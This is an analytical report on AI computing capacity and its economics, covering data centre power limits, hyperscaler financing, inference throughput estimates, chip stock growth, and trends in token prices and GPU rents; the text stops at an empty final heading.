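The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, but power stations and transmission lines usually take longer. A company can therefore decide in 2028 to open a data centre in 2030, but the grid operator needs to know sooner. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives bottlenecks in energy and technology supply as the reason its central forecast has hardly changed despite booming investment. Shortages of memory and chip packaging add to the delay.

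Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre that needs reliable power has to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses. Other buyers also want gas turbines, and orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for large sites, and estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of it may power data centres by 2030.

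These limits matter most for the forecast of single training runs. In November 2026 the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A ten-gigawatt run would need nearly ten times that. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, a single site could support such a run in the second half of 2029. A developer could also spread the run over several sites, as Google did for an early Gemini model. Inference is easier to spread because different sites can handle requests from different users, so a shortage of very large grid connections would slow training more than inference.

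### Paying for it

S&P Global (2026) estimates capital costs at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the ten extra gigawatts in OpenAI's plan would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so its cloud providers would pay much of this upfront and recover it from OpenAI over several years. Their investment is safe only if OpenAI's revenue keeps growing. You and Bye report that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

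According to Epoch AI, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, has grown about 23 per cent a year. On those trends, spending overtook cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The date shifts by about a quarter depending on the starting point, and it differs greatly between companies. Oracle's spending overtook its cash flow first, Amazon's was doing so around mid-2026, and Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose by 30 per cent.

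A company whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, but it must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. If both trends continued, the five companies would need outside money for about 28 per cent of their capital spending a year after it overtook cash flow, and for nearly half after two years. Growth of 70 per cent a year would also take their spending from roughly $700 billion in 2026 to $5.8 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of the current US economy. Few lenders would finance that unless AI had already made the economy much larger. Extrapolating from past spending is therefore a much less reliable way to forecast 2030 than it was to forecast 2026.

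Lenders were still supplying the money in late 2026. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a supplier funds the customer that buys its products, so trouble at one quickly spreads to the other. An August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. The two assessments are compatible, because a developer whose revenue is multiplying may find backers even while the borrowing behind the whole industry becomes riskier.

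Shareholders became more doubtful that autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Chip makers earn their money from new hardware, so their share prices are about the closest thing to a market forecast of how much hardware AI companies will buy. But share prices reflect expected profit, which can also fall because margins shrink or loans become more expensive. After the worst day, 5 November, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

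All of those worries could come true without people using fewer tokens. The fall in share prices is better evidence that investors had come to expect lower profits, or wanted more compensation for risk, than that they expected demand for inference to shrink. It can still reduce the computing power available in 2030, because a company whose share price has fallen has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders may charge it more interest. The company may then postpone a data centre that its customers would have filled.

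## How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Inference capacity is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips can produce for a given model, input length and speed per user. Changing any one of these three can change the capacity by a factor of ten or more.

In tests, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks produced far fewer tokens in total when they served each user faster. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of the results, which were published in November 2026 by MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware tests. One system produced 48,929 output tokens a second while handling 1,536 requests at once, and a system of the same class produced 804 while handling five. Each user got 32 tokens a second on the busier system and 161 on the other. On the busier system, one request in ten also waited more than nine seconds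 for its first token.

Some engineers therefore prefer to measure "goodput", the number of requests per second that finish within set limits on waiting time and speed. Goodput can fall while total output is still rising, because an overloaded machine accepts more requests than it can finish in time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, applies the same idea to agents. Its AgentPerf test replays the recorded work of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once without dropping below a target speed. *TEAS Bench* (2026), from the British university group EPCC, avoids a single score because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

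### One rack running Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of world capacity starts by assuming a particular model, machine and request size. The model is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index and about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Outsiders know too little about the design of closed models to do the same calculation for them. The machine is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together perform 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, slightly more than the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The estimate also requires that each user get at least 35 tokens a second.

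The calculation compares the time for arithmetic with the time for moving data, in each stage, for a batch of *B* users:

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens each | 1 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens each | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |

In prefill, Kimi uses 32 billion weights for each token, so running one user's 8,000 tokens through them takes 512 trillion operations, or 0.71 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about one millisecond. The rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and writing each user's 280 megabytes of stored context takes almost no time. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill speed for any batch of more than one user.

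In decode, reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the batch. Rereading the stored context adds half a millisecond per user over the whole answer. That is a small amount for 8,500 tokens of text because Kimi stores compressed keys and values. The chips run attention directly on the compressed numbers, which takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic but far fewer memory reads. This is a good trade because memory is usually the bottleneck in decode.

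### Overlapping the stages and guessing ahead

Prefill leaves most of the memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle, so running them together uses both. In "chunked prefill", the system splits new users' input into pieces and processes one piece alongside each decode step for current users. The time for a batch is then the larger of the two column totals in the table, about 1.5 × *B* for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × *B* for moving data. The two are equal at about 870 users. Above that, arithmetic takes longer and its time grows in proportion to *B*, so larger batches don't raise total output.

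Speculative decoding targets the 868 milliseconds directly. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next several tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, much as it reads input, and keeps those that match what it would have written. If it keeps three, the rack has produced three tokens for one reading of the weights. Some newer models have the guessing module built in. Epoch AI estimates that good versions of speculative decoding triple decode output at a given batch size and raise total output 1.6- to 2-fold once prefill is included.

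The gain depends heavily on batch size. The next table applies Epoch AI's formulas to four batch sizes. The speculative column assumes that the technique cuts decode's memory traffic to a third and that wrong guesses add no arithmetic, which is slightly generous.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, one stage after the other | Stages overlapped | Overlapped, with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
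| 100 | 98,000 | 109,000 | 326,000 |
| 400 | 272,000 | 374,000 | 667,000 |
| 870 | 400,000 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 517,000 | 667,000 | 667,000 |

Overlapping helps most near 870 users, where it raises output by two-thirds. Speculative decoding triples output for 100 users but adds nothing for 870, because the rack then has no spare arithmetic capacity to check guesses. It also lets the rack reach its maximum output with about 220 users instead of 870, so a provider can offer much faster answers without reducing total output.

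### Checking the estimate

Several of Epoch AI's published figures are inconsistent. The article first gives decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user and then uses 0.5. With 0.3, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 1,090 users, and the rack's maximum rises from 667,000 tokens a second to 769,000. The article also describes the 0.3 as the time for each decoding step, but it only makes sense as the time for all 1,000 tokens. Its formula for the average length of text during decode gives 4,500 tokens, although the calculation of memory reads correctly uses 8,500. It gives the rack's theoretical output as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another. Both are below 667,000, probably because Epoch AI's full model accounts for attention overlapping less neatly than the rest of the work.

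None of these slips changes the result by more than about 15 per cent, but the formulas predicted, on average, five times the real output in Epoch AI's 111 test runs, which came from the public benchmark InferenceX. Epoch AI therefore applied the efficiencies it had fitted to those runs (65 per cent for arithmetic and 30 per cent for bandwidth) and added five milliseconds to each decode step for delays such as communication between chips.

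With these corrections, Epoch AI estimates that the rack produces 400,000 tokens a second. A rough check gives a similar answer. At 65 per cent efficiency, each request needs 2.3 milliseconds of arithmetic instead of 1.5. A user who gets the minimum of 35 tokens a second waits 28.6 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Delays take up five of those seconds, and the rest is enough for about 10,200 requests, or 357,000 tokens a second. If speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third, the delays shrink and output rises to 408,000 tokens a second.

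The correction is less certain for large racks than for small groups of chips. The biggest Kimi tests in the benchmark used far fewer than 72 chips, so the estimate for a full rack is an extrapolation. The formulas were more accurate in tests with high output, which is somewhat reassuring because a full rack would have the highest output.

### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough chips for about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300, which does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast. At 400,000 tokens a second for the first kind and 600,000 for the second, they could produce 23 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's own figure is 20 billion. Longer inputs bring it down steeply:

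| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the total number of tokens that the chips process. This total falls less than threefold between the first row and the last, while output falls 40-fold. Most of the drop in output comes from having to read 16 times as much text for every answer.

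Attention causes the rest of the drop in output. It requires about 32 million comparisons between tokens for an input of 8,000 tokens and about 8 billion, or 256 times as many, for an input of 128,000. Passing the longer input through the weights takes 11 milliseconds of arithmetic. If output falls 40-fold, the whole request must take about 60 milliseconds, so attention accounts for most of that time.

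The 500 million figure is probably too low for coding agents, which are the main users of such long inputs. Epoch AI assumes the chips process all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request, but most of an agent's input is text it has already sent. If the provider has stored the context for 95 per cent of the input, prefill covers only 6,400 tokens. Each of those tokens still attends to the whole text, but the arithmetic per request falls from 60 milliseconds to roughly 10. Decode must still read 4.5 gigabytes of stored context per user for every token. At the measured efficiency, these reads take 26 milliseconds per answer, so memory becomes the limit instead of arithmetic. The rack could handle three to six times as many requests as Epoch AI estimates, depending on how much speculative decoding reduces the reads.

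SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes that an agent alternates between sending requests to the model, running tools and waiting, and that its stored context takes up memory the whole time. In a test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, first with only the chips' own high-bandwidth memory and then with a shared pool of flash storage for older context. Nexithon Technologies reports that the flash storage raised output per chip 3.7-fold. Without it, 60 per cent of the prefill work went on text that the system had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, and the result from one server may not carry over to a whole data centre, but both runs used the same chips.

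Epoch AI reckons that the 48,000 racks hold only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the true total is higher. But the estimate also assumes that every rack serves customers around the clock, with none training models or sitting idle at night, which overstates output. The number of tokens also depends on the model. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Even allowing for a larger profit margin at OpenAI, Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller, in which case the same racks would produce fewer tokens running GPT-5.5.

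### The stock of chips and yearly additions

The May article projected that token capacity, for a fixed model and input length, would grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold, but Epoch AI expected the slower of the two to limit growth in the long run. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) reported that the computing power sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. That rate is not directly comparable, because token capacity depends on the total stock of chips, not just new sales.

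That difference explains part of the gap, but the choice of years explains more. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, according to the method quoted in Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The trend began in 2022, so it included the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly sales of H100s and H200s rose from 57,000 to 422,000 between the first and fourth quarters of 2023, but only to 681,000 by the fourth quarter of 2024. It now puts growth in additions at roughly sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One year at the first rate and two at the second average about 3.3-fold a year, which matches the older figure.

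The stock's growth lags such a surge because it depends on how large each year's additions are relative to the stock already installed. Since the stock tripled in 2025, that year's additions were twice the stock at the end of 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. The table's values for other years are calculated from these two figures, assuming that additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and 2027 and that nobody retires old chips.

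| Year | Additions (stock at end of 2024 = 1) | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6-fold |

So a stock that tripled in 2025 is consistent with additions growing 2.5-fold a year, and the stock's growth should slow towards that rate. Over 2026 and 2027 the stock would grow 6.8-fold. A forecast that still uses the older rate of 3.4-fold a year gives 11.6-fold growth, which overstates computing power at the end of 2027 by about 70 per cent.

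Growth could be faster or slower than 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Its data end in July, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of Rubin. Single quarters can also be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

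The size of the stock is less certain than its growth. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the total for January 2026 at just over 15 million. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in the May estimate would come to about 8 million, which is more than half of that total, not the 40 per cent given in the May article. Epoch AI may have raised its estimate of the total between the two articles. If 40 per cent is right, the stock was closer to 20 million.

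### The Inference Performance Index

Newer chips produce more tokens for the same arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to measure the difference. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many tokens each kind of chip could produce on a fixed set of agent workloads, as a multiple of Nvidia's GB300. An H100 has 40 per cent of a GB300's 8-bit arithmetic speed, the older measure, but only about 4 per cent of its inference capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' account of the index.

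Kimi K2.6 illustrates how the gap can get so large. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The weights take up 500, which leaves room for the stored context of 31 users with 128,000 tokens each, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and also needs only one copy of the weights, so it has room for nearly 4,500 such users, or 62 per chip. The server also takes 19 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, compared with 0.9 for the rack, and each read serves far fewer users.

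Much of the advantage comes from the links between chips. The index rates a GB300 in a group of 72 at about 1.9 times a B300 in a group of eight, although the two use the same silicon. In larger groups, more chips share one copy of the weights, which frees memory and shortens each read. H100-equivalents leave out this effect and the 4-bit arithmetic that the Kimi estimate relies on.

The 25-fold figure comes from a model of how chips behave, but tests give it some support. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that GB300 systems scored about 20 times higher on AgentPerf than Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because AgentPerf mainly measures agents per megawatt of electricity, not per chip. The ratio could also be very different for another workload. Zhao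 and Liu point out that agents vary widely in how much memory and bandwidth they need for a given amount of arithmetic. A short chat with a small model would make little use of the GB300's extra memory.

The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agentic inference comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which combines the index with data on chip sales. Computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year, close to the 2.7-fold growth of the stock in the table above. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from the changing mix of chips. In a simplified example, a fleet has 100 H100-equivalents of computing power, 62 in H100s and 38 in GB300s. Per unit of computing power, a GB300 has ten times the inference capacity of an H100, so the fleet's capacity is 62 + 380 = 442. If the owner adds 160 H100-equivalents, all in GB300s, computing power grows 2.6-fold and capacity grows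 4.6-fold, to 2,042.

In the example, most of that bonus disappears in the following year. GB300s by then make up three-quarters of the fleet's computing power, so adding more of them hardly changes the mix. If computing power grows 2.6-fold again, the world's capacity for agents grows only threefold. Capacity would keep growing 4.6-fold a year only if the number of chips rose much faster, or if a new generation improved on the GB300 in memory and communication about as much as the GB300 improved on the H100.

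## What a unit of computation costs, and how fast the cost falls

How fast the stock of chips grows depends partly on what a chip costs, and "the cost of compute" can mean at least four things:

- performance per dollar, a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its purchase price
- performance per watt, the same speed divided by the power the chip draws
- cost per token, what a provider spends to produce a token with one particular model
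- price at fixed ability, what a customer pays for a result of a given quality from whichever model supplies it most cheaply

An invented example shows how differently measures of cost can change. A provider replaces a $25,000 chip, which performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and draws 1,000 watts, with a $40,000 chip that performs 2,400 trillion operations a second and draws 2,000 watts. The new chip reads memory only 20 per cent faster, and memory speed limits this provider's decoding, so output rises only from 1,000 to 1,200 tokens a second. Later the provider switches to a smaller model that generates five times as many tokens a second but needs twice as many for the same task. Each chip lasts four years, and the provider always charges twice what it pays for chips.

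| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar (billion operations a second) | 40 | 60 | up 50% |
| Performance per watt (trillion operations a second) | 1.0 | 1.2 | up 20% |
| Chip cost per million tokens, original model | 20 cents | 26 cents | up 33% |
| Price of a task that took the original model a million tokens | 40 cents | 21 cents | down 47% |

The original model is more expensive to run on the new chip, because the provider pays for arithmetic capacity that the model's decoding can't use. The smaller model more than offsets that increase, and the customer sees only the figure in the last row.

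### Performance per dollar

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI combined its estimates of quarterly sales and prices for 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = sum of (peak performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

with both sums covering all 24 chips. Peak performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. After inflation, the average dollar bought 49 per cent more performance each year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 66 per cent.

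Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose only 6 per cent a year, because most spending went on H100s and H200s, and Epoch AI estimates that an H100 still cost $26,000 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell took nearly four-fifths of spending and average performance per dollar rose less than 3 per cent, so the next jump probably depends on Nvidia's Rubin chips.

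A gain in performance per dollar of 49 per cent a year also looks about right over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which works out to the same annual rate over nine years. As a rougher check, Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost 3.5-fold, which implies about 43 per cent more computing per dollar each year.

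The study's main bias is in its prices. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell chips to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, including the seller's profit. Google and Amazon had their chips made for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 has 2.3 times. But an outside buyer would probably pay more for the TPU than Google did. The comparison of custom chips with GPUs covers how much of the TPU's advantage comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

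The bias has little effect on the trend. The table is calculated from Epoch AI's published data, and its last column covers only Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | All 24 chips (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Main Nvidia chips only |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.33 | 2.13 |

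A trend fitted to the Nvidia chips alone gives growth of 48 per cent a year. Cheap custom chips raise the average by about 9 per cent at the end of 2025 but hardly change its growth rate, because Nvidia's chips accounted for most of the spending throughout. If custom chips gain a much larger share, mixing cost prices with sale prices will start to distort the trend as well.

Using peak speed as the measure is a bigger problem for inference. The GB300 is faster than the GB200 only in 4-bit arithmetic, so its higher peak speed doesn't help a model that needs 8 bits. For other work, peak speed understates progress. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100, and on Epoch AI's index of inference performance it has about 25 times the capacity for running agents. It therefore has about 15 times the capacity per dollar, before counting the more expensive racks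 and networks it needs.

### Performance per watt

Energy efficiency has improved somewhat more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year at record-breaking AI sites and about a third a year at OpenAI. Both rates are for whole data centres, so they can include more efficient cooling as well as better chips.

Electricity costs little compared with a new chip. A 1,000-watt chip needs about two kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, or about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year at full load. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,400 a year. Over four years the total is about $5,600, or 14 per cent of the price of a $40,000 chip. Performance per watt matters more where the grid connection is the limit. A site limited to 100 megawatts can do 40 per cent more work with chips that are 40 per cent more efficient, whatever it pays for electricity.

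Google's own figures fell much faster because they measure energy per user request. In August 2025 the company reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier, and attributed most of the drop to its models and software. The number is plausible. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, assumes 0.0005 watt-hours per token, so 0.24 watt-hours would cover 480 tokens, about the length of a chatbot's answer. But a median doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use, and Google's excludes video and images. The median could also drop sharply if the app began sending ordinary questions to a smaller model.

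In February 2026, Google told investors that it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 per cent over 2025, a 4.5-fold fall. It attributed the fall to model optimisation, efficiency and fuller use of its machines. Google didn't define the unit, so outsiders can't tell whether each model became cheaper to run or more requests went to cheap models. The figure doesn't conflict with the 33-fold fall in energy, which covers different years and measures a different quantity.

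### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls by tracking the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six tests. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the steepest falls came in the final year, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue.

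The upper end of that range probably overstates what customers gained. Epoch AI compared prices per token, but a reasoning model can cost less per token and use many more tokens. Developers may also tune cheap models to popular tests, or train them on the questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges these weaknesses and puts the fall at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in April 2025. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much, but the total bill was about two-thirds lower.

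*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by pricing the whole test. The researchers multiplied the tokens each model used by what the cheapest provider charged at the time, with prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. The price fell 5- to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics questions. It fell almost half as fast when every model was included.

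The average combines very different rates of decline. On the science questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A result that only the newest model can achieve is very expensive at first, so its price can fall a lot, but a simple task may already run on a model so small that shrinking it further saves little. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices, too few to establish that there was any progress.

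The most recent estimate is lower. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price per token fell about 70 per cent a year, or 3.3-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026, after adjusting for each model's ability, speed and maximum input length, among other things. The estimate gives more weight to models that customers use more, and many customers don't switch to the best bargain as soon as it appears. It also leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens.

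The same study found that the listed price of an existing model version generally doesn't fall. Instead, developers release new versions that offer more capability for the money, and customers move to them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, fits this pattern. OpenAI says it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI*.

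Customers have received most of the improvement as better models rather than lower prices. The average price they paid per token fell only 17 per cent a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell 70 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a complete test on the latest models cost as much as before or more, because newer models were larger or reasoned for longer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models by market tier and finds that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Those prices fell only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than the price at fixed ability, perhaps because the models in each tier keep getting better.

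### Hardware, software and margins

*Photons = Tokens* gives six causes of the fall in price, taken from a 2024 analysis by the investor Guido Appenzeller: better chips, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, better serving software, smaller models, better training and thinner profit margins. It doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how fast the cost falls from the prices of open models, which any company can download and host. Competition should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models, so falling prices mostly reflect better technology. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to what they call algorithmic progress, which combines smaller models, better software and shorter answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying estimates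 as about 1.3-fold a year from hardware and 3.22-fold (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75) from algorithms on the science questions.

For a total fall of sevenfold a year, in the middle of the 5- to 10-fold range, the split would be

7 ≈ 1.3 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.7 (everything else)

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about an eighth of the fall, algorithms for three-fifths and other factors for a quarter. Those other factors include thinner margins on closed models and any technical lead those models gained over open ones. The shares are very uncertain. Algorithms would account for about a fifth of the fall at one end of the interval and nearly all of it at the other. Epoch AI's newer estimate for hardware, 49 per cent a year, would raise the hardware share to about a fifth if it also held for the chips that served these models.

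Dividing the algorithmic part further is mostly guesswork, because the pieces overlap. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the bytes read per weight during decoding to a quarter, and mixture-of-experts designs and speculative decoding bring further savings. A provider can make each of these gains only once, so the yearly rate can continue only if engineers keep finding new ones. Epoch AI expects that a model below some size can't be a capable general agent, however well trained, and notes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

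Developers also achieve some of the saving by spending more on training. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train it on data generated by a large model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference computing tenfold in such ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training. This pays off for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but if few people use the model, its total cost can rise even though its price per token falls.

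### Why rents rose while tokens became cheaper

The hourly price of renting a chip rose in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose about 40 per cent at the midpoint, from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. From February on, H100s without a contract were sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to a surge in demand, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, use of open models soared, and AI companies spent newly raised money on chips.

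Rents for newer chips rose later in the year. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, compares two rental price indexes for Nvidia's B200 over the three months to early December. SemiAnalysis's index rose 20 per cent, from $5.52 to $6.62 an hour, and the data company Ornn's rose 40 per cent, from $6.38 to $8.92.

Meanwhile the price of tokens fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. But the rent is a price per hour and the other is a price per token, and what connects them is the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour:

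chip cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens per hour

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost 20 cents. A year later the rent is $2.60, but a smaller model and better software have tripled the output. The cost per million tokens has fallen 57 per cent, to 8.7 cents, although the rent has risen 30 per cent. Rising rents and falling token prices are therefore not enough to show that margins are shrinking. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence for Phillips' conclusion, since computing took a larger share of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

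Better software can even push rents up. If an hour on an H100 produces three times as many useful tokens, a customer can afford to pay more for the hour, provided cheaper tokens attract enough extra use. New chips with better performance per dollar would eventually bring rents down, but only as fast as factories can make them and data centres can get power for them. Until then, the owners of existing chips benefit from the shortage.

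In spring 2026, a shortage held rents for older chips far above the level that newer chips would justify. *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter from Temple 8 Capital, puts a B200's output at about 12,300 tokens a second and an H100's at 3,000, so a customer who could choose freely would pay about a quarter as much for the H100. In April SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 an hour, which would make an H100 worth about 90 cents, yet customers were signing one-year H100 contracts at more than twice that. The comparison mixes an index with contract prices, and not all software runs well in the B200's 4-bit format, but the gap is too large for those reasons alone, and many customers probably couldn't get a B200.

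Estimates of how much rents rose depend on which price is used. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 stayed near $2.80 from November 2025 to March 2026 while prices for one-year contracts jumped, probably because the index gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes the B200 and B300, which were hardly available in October 2024, so better chips entering the group must account for much of the rise.

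The length of the contract matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects figures on what builders earn per megawatt of data centre. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Construction cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. An AI company that signed long contracts before the shortage can therefore run the same chips far more cheaply than a rival that needs capacity next month.

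The market for AI chips showed signs of softening in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an excess of supply that had appeared suddenly in the preceding weeks. The index companies that Сизов cites saw only a small, one-off dip, after a new American rule restricted Chinese customers from renting advanced chips. One cloud executive thought the rule might return about a gigawatt of computing power to the market, which wouldn't be enough to cause a glut. Both accounts could be right, because servers can go unsold for lack of a powered building to house them while chips that are already running stay scarce.

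### Memory prices and the value of old chips

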